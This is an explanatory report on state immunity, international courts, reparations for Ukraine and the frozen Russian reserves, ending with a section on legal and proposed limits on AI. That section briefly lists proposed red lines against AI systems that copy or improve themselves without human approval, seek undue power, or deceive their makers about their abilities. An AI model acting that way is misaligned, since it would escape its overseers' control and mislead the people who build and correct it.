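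The dispute depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Opponents of an exception treat functional immunity as the rule and ask for widespread practice supporting any departure from it. Supporters can reply that immunity is itself a customary rule, so anyone claiming it for genocide should have to show that states have accepted it for that crime, and there is little practice of that kind either. The reply is attractive but hard to reconcile with the article's wording, that immunity "shall not apply", and with the Commission's aim of finding exceptions. On the evidence available in 2026, the exception is law in a number of countries, mostly European, and a proposal elsewhere.

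Carlos Argüello Gómez, the Nicaraguan member, objected to the pattern of the cases as well as their number. He said that the judgments supporters relied on all concerned officials of developing countries whose governments were at odds with the country holding the trial. This resembles the complaint about lists of terrorist states, but the remedy is different because Article 6 applies to officials of every state. The selectivity comes from prosecutors, and an independent prosecutor could correct it without a change in the law.

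Members of the Commission also disagreed about whether the official commentary should classify the article. Zagaynov and others wanted it to acknowledge that the exception was new. Grossman saw merit in leaving the matter open, because he expected the articles to become the basis of a treaty and states could then argue about it themselves. The Commission adopted the commentary between 14 and 21 July. It spent four meetings on the 30 paragraphs about article 6, and in one of those meetings it completed only one paragraph and a footnote.

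That autumn the articles went to the General Assembly. On 29 October Maksim Musikhin, head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, said that Russia remained committed to officials' immunity from foreign criminal jurisdiction without any exceptions, according to *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Such statements may help Russia argue later that it objected early enough not to be bound by any new customary rule. Fedorov and colleagues expected the Assembly to take note of the articles and postpone any decision on a treaty.

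### Two rulings on Syria

On 25 July 2025 France's Court of Cassation decided two Syrian cases that show the difference between personal and functional immunity. In the first, French judges had issued a warrant in November 2023 for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, over chemical attacks in August 2013 that killed more than a thousand people. The Court annulled the warrant because Assad was still in office when the judges issued it. It held that a serving head of state has complete personal immunity in foreign courts, even for crimes against humanity.

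By then rebels had driven Assad from power, and he had fled to Russia. The Court noted that judges could issue new warrants now that he was no longer president, and they did so within days. The first warrant had been unlawful because it was issued while he was still in office, so a second one for the same attacks could be lawful.

The other case concerned Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank. French investigators suspected him of complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity because the bank had allegedly financed the government that committed them. As a central banker, he had only functional immunity. The Court held that this immunity does not protect foreign officials from prosecution for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, and allowed the case to continue.

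The Mayaleh ruling is stronger evidence for the exception than most of the cases Forteau criticised, because the judges addressed immunity directly and changed French law. In 2021 the same court had upheld the immunity of the American officials in the Guantánamo case. But no Syrian government was likely to defend Mayaleh after Assad's fall, and French courts have not yet applied the exception to an official whose government is powerful and objects.

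Ana might not benefit from the French ruling even if Country A adopted it. Three weeks of torture by two policemen is a war crime only in an armed conflict, and a crime against humanity only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Prosecutors would have to connect her case with many others, or rely on the Convention against Torture as in *Pinochet*.

### Arrest warrants from The Hague

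The fourth route in *Arrest Warrant* is mainly through the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, has about 125 parties, which do not include China, India, Israel, Russia or the United States.

Under Article 27, the Rome Statute applies regardless of official position, and immunities do not prevent the ICC from exercising jurisdiction. But the ICC has no police and depends on states to make arrests. Article 98 prevents it from asking a state to surrender someone if this would require that state to violate another state's immunity, unless the other state waives it. The two articles are compatible when all the states involved are parties, because each accepted Article 27 when it joined. They are harder to reconcile when the suspect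 leads a state that never joined.

Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, was such a suspect. The UN Security Council had referred the situation in Darfur to the ICC in 2005, and the ICC issued warrants for him in 2009 and 2010. In March 2017 he attended a summit in Jordan, and Jordan, a party to the Statute, let him leave. Jordan argued that Article 98 entitled it to respect his immunity.

In May 2019 the ICC's appeals judges held unanimously that Jordan should have arrested Omar al-Bashir while he was president of Sudan. They reasoned that customary law has never recognised a head of state's immunity before an international court, and that a state which arrests someone at such a court's request is helping the court rather than exercising its own jurisdiction. They also reasoned that the Security Council had ordered Sudan to cooperate fully, which put Sudan in much the same position as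 a party to the Rome Statute.

The second reason is more secure, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The first has attracted a lot of criticism. Even if a president has no immunity before an international court, an arrest by Jordanian police takes place in Jordan, and Sudan had never given up its president's immunity from arrest by foreign police. Two states cannot remove a third state's rights by signing a treaty with each other. The appeals judges needed a customary rule about arrest, but most of their examples concerned trial.

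The ICC has since had to rely more on the weaker reason. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The Security Council had made no referral, so the ICC's jurisdiction came from Ukraine's consent. Putin visited Mongolia, a party to the Statute, in September 2024, and Mongolia did not arrest him. It argued that customary law gave him both personal and functional immunity and that it knew of no exception for arrests sought by an international court. The following month ICC judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations.

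Hungary made a similar argument about Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the ICC had issued a warrant in November 2024 over alleged crimes in Gaza. During his visit to Budapest in April 2025, Hungary announced that it would leave the ICC. The judges found against Hungary in July 2025. They referred both cases to the assembly of the Statute's parties, which can criticise a member but has no real means of punishing it.

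Nobody made an arrest, although the declarations were clear. Neither government had much reason to fear the finding, since Mongolia lies between Russia and China and buys most of its fuel from Russia, and Hungary was withdrawing from the treaty.

The United States has gone beyond refusing to cooperate. After an executive order of February 2025, it sanctioned the ICC's chief prosecutor, and by the end of that year it had also sanctioned eight judges and two deputy prosecutors, mostly over the investigations of Israeli and American conduct. It imposed more sanctions in October 2026. These sanctions freeze a person's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them, and banks elsewhere often refuse such customers too. American officials argue that the ICC has no authority over nationals of countries that have not joined it. The objection is respectable, but the ICC's supporters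 answer that any country may try foreigners for crimes on its territory and may delegate that power to an international court.

### A special tribunal for aggression

The International Criminal Court cannot try Russian leaders for the decision to invade Ukraine. Its statute excludes aggression by nationals of states that have not joined the court, such as Russia, unless the Security Council refers the case, and Russia would veto a referral. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, signed an agreement to create a special tribunal solely for the crime of aggression against Ukraine.

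The founders disagreed about personal immunity. On 28 June 2024 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a tribunal before which such immunity would not apply (Uribe Bustamante 2026, *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*). The governments that negotiated the statute were more cautious. They let the prosecutor investigate and indict a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, but the proceedings then stop until that person leaves office or their state waives immunity. Other suspects can be tried in their absence.

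Those who wanted the Ukrainian tribunal to try serving leaders could cite *Arrest Warrant*, which allows such trials before "certain international criminal courts". They could also cite the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which held in 2004 that Charles Taylor had no immunity from an indictment issued while he was president of Liberia. An agreement between Sierra Leone and the United Nations created that court, so the Ukrainian tribunal looks somewhat similar. They could add that aggression is a crime of leaders, so if the tribunal has to wait until the president, the prime minister and the foreign minister leave office, it cannot yet try the three people most likely to have committed it.

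The difficulty is the source of the tribunal's authority. If that authority comes from Ukraine's courts, the tribunal may not try a serving foreign president, because those courts may not. The United Nations backed the Sierra Leone court, whereas this tribunal is backed by the Council of Europe, a regional body that expelled Russia in 2022. If 46 states could end a president's immunity by agreeing to call their court international, it is hard to see why five could not. A court can avoid this objection if it acts for the international community as a whole, and support from a large majority of the General Assembly would help to show that it does. Under the statute's compromise, the tribunal does not have to settle the question while Putin remains in office.

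## Seizing state assets, and compensation outside the courts

If Ana wins her case in Country A and Country B refuses to pay, she has to find property she can legally seize. Immunity from execution covers most of the property a foreign state keeps abroad, and the other ways to get compensation depend on governments rather than on her.

### Villa Vigoni

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated this immunity separately in *Germany v. Italy*. The Distomo claimants had registered a legal charge, a kind of mortgage, on the German cultural centre Villa Vigoni in June 2007. Italy did not defend the charge and told the Court it would not object to an order cancelling it. The Court still ruled on the charge because Italy had only suspended it while the case was pending.

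The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 113 of its judgment that the immunity of a state's property abroad "goes further" than the state's immunity from trial, and that courts must apply the two separately. It could therefore rule on the charge without deciding whether the Greek courts should have tried Germany.

Germany relied on Article 19 of the 2004 UN Convention on immunity, which forbids seizure after a judgment, with three exceptions:

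- The state has expressly consented to the seizure, for example in a treaty, an arbitration agreement or a written contract.
- The state has set the property aside to satisfy the claim.
- The state uses the property, or intends to use it, for something other than non-commercial government purposes. The property must also be in the country of the court and have a connection with the entity that the claimant sued.

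Torture victims cannot negotiate a government's consent to seizure in advance, as a bank can in a loan contract. A government that denies the torture will not set money aside for them either, so in practice they have only the third exception.

The drafters had argued at length over Article 19, and the Court declined to decide whether all of it was customary law. It held only that custom requires at least one of three conditions before a state's property can be seized: the state's consent, allocation of the property to the claim, or use of the property for something other than non-commercial government purposes. Villa Vigoni, which Germany used for cultural exchange under a 1986 agreement with Italy, met none of them. This minimum did not include a connection between the property and the entity sued, so claimants can still argue that custom lets them seize one ministry's commercial property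 for the debts of another.

Article 21 of the Convention narrows the third exception by listing property that never counts as commercial, including embassy bank accounts, military equipment and the property of central banks. National courts had protected embassy accounts long before the Convention. In *Alcom v. Colombia* (1984), a company with an unpaid English judgment against Colombia tried to collect from the embassy's London account. The House of Lords refused because the embassy used the account for its general running costs, even though some of the money went on ordinary purchases.

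Central bank reserves are often the largest asset a state has abroad. Families of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks won judgments against the Taliban and tried to collect from about $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves in New York. A US appeals court ruled against them and in 2026 declined to reconsider, according to Legal 500's *State And Diplomatic Immunity* (2026).

### American judgments against Iran

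In June 2016 Iran said that American courts had awarded more than $56 billion against it in terrorism cases, including about $30 billion in punitive damages. A 2002 statute lets the winning plaintiffs seize assets that the US government has frozen, but only to collect compensatory damages. However, Iran keeps very little property in the United States.

The main exception was about $1.75 billion in bonds that Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, held through intermediaries in New York. More than a thousand people had claims to the bonds, many arising from the 1983 bombing of a barracks in Beirut that killed 241 American servicemen. In 2012 Congress passed a law that made these particular assets available to the claimants and identified their lawsuit by its docket number. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to two in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016).

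Most other claimants have to rely on a public fund that Congress created in 2015. Its money comes largely from penalties on banks and companies that broke US sanctions. The fund counts only compensatory damages, up to $20 million for one person and $35 million for a family, and divides what it has among the eligible claimants. It allocated roughly $1 billion in each of its first three rounds, between 2017 and 2020, but about $100 million in the fourth. The state that lost in court pays nothing, as with Italy's fund for victims of the Third Reich.

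Iran challenged the seizures at the ICJ in *Certain Iranian Assets*. The 1955 treaty between the two countries did not cover state immunity, so Iran relied on the clauses protecting "companies". In March 2023 the Court held by ten votes to five that Bank Markazi was not a company for this purpose, because it had bought the bonds as part of its sovereign work as a central bank. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction over the $1.75 billion. The bank's sovereign function, which would normally strengthen a claim to immunity, excluded it from the protection of the only treaty Iran could use.

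Iran did win on other assets. American courts had let claimants collect the Iranian government's debts from separate Iranian companies. The ICJ found this unreasonable by twelve votes to three, and held by thirteen to two that the United States owed Iran compensation. Disregarding the legal separation between a state and its companies gives victims more property to seize, but in this case it also made the United States liable to Iran, which had not paid them.

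### Settlements between governments

Governments often avoid the problem of seizing state assets by settling claims among themselves. In a lump-sum settlement, one state pays another a fixed amount, and the recipient gives up its own and its citizens' claims. A national commission may then divide the money among the claimants. The United States settled terrorism claims against Libya this way in 2008 for $1.5 billion.

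A settlement between states provides money without anyone having to find property to seize. But the victims don't take part in the negotiations, the sum depends on the bargaining power of the two states, and no judge finds that anyone broke the law. The state that receives the money may also spend it on something other than compensating the victims. In a 1965 agreement, Japan gave South Korea $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans, and the two states declared all claims between them and their citizens settled "completely and finally". South Korea put most of the money into industry and roads. Forced labourers and "comfort women" were still suing half a century later, partly over whether the agreement had covered their claims.

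In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended that governments consult injured citizens and pass on any compensation the governments obtain, but it did not call this a duty. People injured by their own government are even less likely to get a settlement, because they usually have no other state to negotiate for them. If Ana had been a citizen of Country B, Country A would probably have left her out.

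A claims commission is more systematic, since it examines individual losses and can work even when the states no longer trust each other. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council set one up in 1991 and made Iraq contribute a share of its oil revenue. By early 2022 the commission had paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to a commission after their war of 1998 to 2000, but gave it no source of money to pay awards. In 2009 it awarded about $161 million to Eritrea and $174 million to Ethiopia, and neither state paid the other.

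### Ukraine's register and claims commission

Russia can veto any Security Council plan like the one for Iraq, so Ukraine and its supporters worked through the General Assembly. In November 2022 the Assembly called for a reparation mechanism, but it could not compel Russia to fund one. The Council of Europe created the first part of the mechanism, a Register of Damage, in May 2023.

The Register records claims over harm since 24 February 2022, the date of the full-scale invasion. It opened in April 2024 with claims for damage to housing and now has 43 categories for people, companies and the Ukrainian state, including torture, forced labour and deportation. *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (Yaremko, 2026) reports that it had received 86,000 claims in January, and *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports 210,000 by late November.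 It had entered over 65,000 claims by the end of September, according to *Міжнародний Реєстр збитків відкрив для подання всі 43 категорії заяв* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН. Entry means that a claim is admissible, but Ukraine's justice ministry has stressed that it is not a decision to pay.

The second part is a commission to decide the claims. Under the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), which states began signing in The Hague on 16 December 2025, the commission will assess each claim and set the amount due. It will treat Russia as responsible for the damage its unlawful acts caused, so claimants will not have to prove that general responsibility again. State immunity should be no obstacle, since the commission is an administrative body, not another state's court. But a treaty cannot impose duties on a state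 that has not joined it, and the third part, a compensation fund, is still only a possibility.

Thirty-five states and the European Union signed in the first days. Canada became the first signatory outside Europe in May 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Canada first outside Europe to sign Intl Claims Commission Convention for Ukraine* (2026). By November, 40 states and the EU had signed, according to LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Register. The convention needs 25 ratifications and enough money for the commission to start work. The justice ministry counted eleven ratifications on 3 December, but a few days earlier Ukraine's foreign minister had said that thirteen more were needed, which implies twelve.

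Even after the convention enters into force, any of the largest contributors to the commission's budget could delay the start of its work. All of them must vote in favour before the commission can take over the Register's work or set up panels to decide claims, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. Russia could join only if it accepted responsibility, agreed to pay the awards and reimbursed the other members' costs. Magliveras (2025), a Greek professor of international law, criticised the last condition before the signing, because another article already makes Russia bear the costs once it joins. More importantly, no Russian government is likely to accept these terms unless it loses the war or badly wants something in return.

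### The frozen reserves

The obvious source of money is the Russian central bank's reserves, about $300 billion of which Western governments froze in 2022. The EU's share is around €210 billion. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, had €204 billion of Russian state assets in September 2026.

In December 2025 the EU considered a "reparations loan" to Ukraine. The EU would have borrowed cash from Euroclear, lent Ukraine up to €165 billion and asked for repayment only once Russia had paid war damages (Dawn, *EU agrees to freeze Russian assets*, 2025). Russia would formally have kept its claim against Euroclear. Belgium resisted because it feared having to find the money if Russia won in court or the freeze ended. EU leaders instead agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion from the EU's own borrowing.

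The EU also made a less noticed decision that month, which may last longer. It used emergency powers to extend the freeze indefinitely by a qualified majority, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine*. Until then, the freeze had depended on a unanimous vote every six months, which gave Hungary a chance to extract concessions.

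#### Whether using them would be a lawful countermeasure

Some lawyers think that state immunity does not protect the reserves here, because Article 19 concerns seizures "in connection with a proceeding before a court" and the EU acted by legislation. The wording supports this reading, but it would be strange if a government could seize assets by decree when its courts may not. Legal 500 reports that Russia's central bank brought two challenges, in February and September 2026, arguing that the EU's measures conflict with sovereign and central bank immunity.

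If immunity does apply, the EU needs a justification for overriding it. The usual candidate is the law of countermeasures, which allows an injured state to suspend obligations it owes to the wrongdoer. A countermeasure must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

Supporters of using the reserves have a good case on proportionality, since estimates put the cost of reconstruction at almost three times what Euroclear holds. They can also point out that countermeasures may seek reparation as well as an end to the fighting. They argue that the reversibility requirement is no obstacle, because Russia would lose nothing if each euro transferred reduced its debt to Ukraine. In an opinion article, *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, Firestone (2026) goes further and contends that such a transfer is the only lawful way to take Russia's own money.

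Opponents reply, first, that the reserves are in Belgium, which Russia has not attacked, while the injured state is Ukraine. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility leave open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures over breaches of obligations *erga omnes*, because the Commission found too little practice at the time. Later freezes of Libyan, Syrian and Russian assets have strengthened the argument that uninjured states may do so, but hardly any of that practice involves spending the money. The United States did take about $1.7 billion of frozen Iraqi funds in 2003, but it was at war with Iraq.

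The second objection is that if the EU spends the reserves, it cannot return them when Russia complies, so Russia loses one reason to comply. Reducing Russia's debt would partly answer this objection, but nobody has yet determined what Russia owes. The debts are also between different parties, since Euroclear owes money to Russia's central bank, while Russia owes money to Ukraine and to Ukrainians.

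The freeze is fairly easy to defend as a countermeasure, because the EU can lift it when Russia pays. Spending the capital now is much harder to justify. Using it to pay awards from the claims commission would be better, because the amounts would correspond to losses that someone had examined. But Russia has not accepted the commission's authority and would dispute the amounts.

Euroclear earns interest on reserve cash that the sanctions prevent it from paying out, and the EU treats these profits as Euroclear's, not Russia's. They had come to about €8 billion by November 2026, of which €3.8 billion had reached Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*.

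#### The position in December 2026

The EU has still not confiscated the reserves. *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that a letter from several foreign ministers reopened the debate in August. On 18 November, however, the European Commission proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion instead. *EU ambassador says Russia’s frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026) quotes the EU's ambassador in Kyiv as saying that bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible". On 3 December the pro-government Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress.

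Campaigners want to move the assets to an EU custodian, which would protect Euroclear. Euroclear told the European Parliament on 19 November that no proposal had yet shown who would absorb the risk, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*. It has reason for concern, because in May a Moscow court ordered it to pay Russia's central bank 18.17 trillion roubles, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. Russia has also put businesses of Nestlé, Auchan and other European companies under "temporary administration", according to UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets*.

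Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, says that the reserves will stay frozen until Russia pays reparations, and that the EU keeps the right to use them if Russia refuses. The reserves give the EU leverage, but governments could also give them up in a peace agreement, and a Ukrainian who has filed a claim for torture could not veto that deal.

### What other states must do

Under Article 41 of the 2001 Articles, when a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, other states must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful, and must not help maintain it. These duties don't depend on a court order or on assets that can be seized, and they apply even to states that have never had a dispute with the wrongdoer.

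The duty of non-recognition works best when the wrongdoer wants a legal status, such as title to land. States can refuse to treat an annexation as valid, to sign treaties that cover the territory or to accept official acts performed there. In 1971 the ICJ told states not to recognise South Africa's presence in Namibia as lawful, but it made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ordinary Namibians would otherwise have suffered for South Africa's breach.

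The ICJ gave the duties more practical content in its July 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territory occupied by Israel since 1967. It held by twelve votes to three that all states must not recognize the unlawful situation as legal or help to maintain it. It added that they must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings with Israel, and take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps to maintain the situation. Customs officers can apply such a rule by checking where goods come from.

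Torture produces information that other states can refuse to use, though it seldom produces a status that they could refuse to recognise. In *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2005), the House of Lords held that British courts may not admit evidence that foreign officials obtained by torture. Lord Bingham cited Article 41 and thought that states had a duty, perhaps with rare exceptions, to reject the fruits of torture. Country A should likewise refuse to use a confession that Country B's police extracted from Ana, and should stop supplying equipment to the unit that held her.

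The duty to cooperate is the vaguest of the three. Article 41 does not specify what or how much states must do, so a government can issue a statement and claim to have complied. The claims commission for Ukraine is one of the more ambitious attempts to cooperate over reparation, but a state that stays out of it does not clearly break the law. Each government also decides for itself, at least at first, whether a breach is serious and whether its own trade helps to maintain the situation it created.

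### Exclusion from benefits

Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that lawyers underrate enforcement of this kind because they compare international law with a modern state, which enforces its law through its own officials, who can use force. Hathaway and Shapiro use the term "outcasting" for another method, in which other members of a community deny a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland, for example, had courts but no police, so a man who defied a judgment could lose the protection of the law, and his neighbours carried out the sentence.

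Their modern examples include the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. If a country loses a trade dispute at the WTO and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, rather than send officers to enforce the ruling. Parties to the Montreal Protocol restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that wants the trade has a reason to join and comply.

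This is a convincing answer to the claim that law without police is not law, but it is less encouraging for victims of torture. Trade rules are reciprocal, so the injured country can withhold the same kind of benefit it lost. Country A cannot answer Ana's torture by torturing citizens of Country B. It has to withhold something else, such as aid, arms or access to its banks, and this works only if Country B needs what Country A controls and cannot get it elsewhere. The freeze affected Russia only because Russia kept much of its reserves in Europe.

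Exclusion from a benefit also depends on who controls that benefit, whatever the rank of the rule at stake. The United States has used its position in world banking against Iran over terrorism and against judges of the International Criminal Court over their investigations. In the second case, it punished people who were trying to enforce the law on war crimes.

Expelling a state can even deprive victims of a remedy. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022. The European Court of Human Rights can still decide complaints about what Russia did before that date, but someone whom Russian forces tortured a month later cannot bring a complaint against Russia there.

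## Absolute limits on AI, and who can enforce them

An absolute limit on AI prohibits building or using an AI system in a particular way, and is meant to hold whatever the benefits. People who campaign for such limits usually call them red lines. None is a peremptory norm, because states have not accepted any of them as one. An army that used AI to pick out the victims of a genocide would violate the existing peremptory norm against genocide, and the victims would face the usual obstacles to a remedy.

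The EU has set some limits on AI by statute, and the Council of Europe has drafted a treaty. Scientists and campaigners have proposed global limits, and AI companies have adopted some for themselves. The table compares them.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Who can find a breach | Who may complain | What follows | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | National authorities, the EU's AI Office and its data protection supervisor | Anyone | Fines, orders, removal from the market | Military, defence and national security; private personal use |
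| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Each state's own oversight bodies | People affected, under national law | Whatever national law provides | Defence; national security |
| Global Call and Beijing statement | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Undecided |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies | The company that wrote the policy | The company; California's attorney general | Employees, internally | A pause or new safeguards; possible fines in California | The company can change the policy |
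| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | No public procedure reported | Nothing that a court can enforce | Companies that did not sign |

### The prohibitions in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of practices. They include manipulative techniques, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Act also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. But EU legislators decided that some benefits outweigh the danger, so police may use it, for example, to search for a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority.

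The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed other parts of the AI Act, introduced two more bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these bans if it puts a system on the market to produce such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without major technical changes.

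Most image generators have lawful purposes, so regulators will have to judge them by their safeguards. The European Union explains in the preamble that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company can therefore comply even if its system occasionally produces a banned image. The law firm William Fry expects, in its guide *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), that a company relying only on its terms of use would find it difficult to show that it had done enough.

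This wording is sensible because almost any capable image generator can produce such pictures if someone tries hard enough, so banning the capability would amount to banning image generators. But it also turns the prohibition into a duty of care for these systems, so a regulator who finds the pictures still has to show that the company was careless.

National authorities enforce Article 5 against most AI systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's institutions.

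The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to give access to its systems. It can fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and add daily penalties if the company defies an order. No international court has comparable powers over a state. Public bodies are less exposed to fines, because each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined, and an EU institution that uses a banned practice can be fined at most €1.5 million.

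Anyone can complain about a breach. Suppose Country A is in the EU and an app there turns photographs of Ana into fake nudes. She can report the app to the national authority, or to the AI Office if the Office supervises it. The Office must answer a national authority's request within four months, but the Omnibus sets no such deadline for answering her. Any fine the Office imposes goes into the EU budget. To get compensation, she would need to use national law on privacy or the use of her image, which the Omnibus leaves in place. If an acquaintance acting privately made the pictures, the AI Act would not apply to him, and she would depend mainly on criminal law.

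The original bans bound companies from 2 February 2025, but the Act gave no regulator the power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In May 2026 member states were still choosing their authorities, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the governments it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because nobody had experience of enforcing it. The EU added the two new bans anyway, after "nudification" apps spread.

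No fine appears to have been imposed under Article 5 by early December 2026. Before enforcement began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no enforcement action had yet emerged. The AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of general-purpose models about security, copyright and training data, which are covered by other parts of the Act rather than Article 5.

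On 2 December the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. The Commission sent these questions under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The article also reports the Commission's view that people can enforce the new bans directly in court.

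#### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses. Under *Recital 24* of its preamble (European Union, 2024), this exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, not on whether a ministry or a private company carries it out. The recital also excludes systems sold for civilian use when they are used for one of these purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore run a social scoring system that Article 5 would forbid a city to run, although human rights law would still apply.

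The drafters justified the military exclusion partly by arguing that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. International law has detailed rules on armed conflict, but after *Germany v. Italy* the victims of a foreign army seldom have a court where they can invoke them.

Viveros Álvarez objects in *Piercing the Veil* that the same AI model can serve civilian and military users, so separate rules let developers look for the forum with the least oversight. The Act partly avoids this problem because it still applies whenever someone uses the model for civilian purposes. But a regulator who cannot inspect a secret use will struggle to check its purpose.

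### A treaty without a list of bans

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing doesn't oblige a state to carry out the treaty, which enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

*The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) points out that the convention asks countries to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention itself doesn't ban any particular system, so a government could consider the matter carefully, ban nothing and still comply.

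The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. A party can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks by other suitable measures.

Parties must make remedies available when AI systems violate human rights, and must report on what they have done to a conference of all the parties. If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method, because no court has automatic jurisdiction. Ana could not take Country A to an international court just for breaking this treaty. If an AI system had violated one of her rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, she could complain to the court in Strasbourg, as she could have done without the new treaty.

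### Red lines that nobody has to obey yet

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which appeared during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call asks governments to agree on international red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

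The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They offer examples without endorsing any particular red line. A state might promise never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons. Governments might ban systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or weapons that kill people without meaningful human control.

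Some of these examples include a condition that somebody would have to interpret. An inspector could fairly easily check whether a weapon has a human operator, but it would be much harder to decide whether an operator who approves a target every few seconds has *meaningful* control. If each government makes that decision about its own weapons, two governments can sign the same absolute prohibition and permit different things.

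The Global Call builds on a statement that Chinese and Western scientists made in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these things. They wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross these lines.

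The statement puts that burden of proof on developers, whereas under the EU's new bans a regulator has to establish that safeguards are inadequate. Putting it on developers would help most with dangers that an outsider can't easily test for. But the statement has no legal force, so no developer has had to meet that burden under it.

#### What governments have done

Governments do not appear to have reached the agreement that the Global Call wanted by 2026. The organisers say they held six workshops in six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is modest evidence of agreement, because the participants had chosen to attend meetings about red lines, and agreeing that a subject is dangerous is easier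 than agreeing on what to prohibit.

States have gone furthest in limiting AI where nuclear weapons are concerned. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly affirmed that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans should retain control over nuclear command systems, including those that incorporate AI. Neither statement provides for inspections or complaints, and no government is likely to let foreigners examine its nuclear command system.

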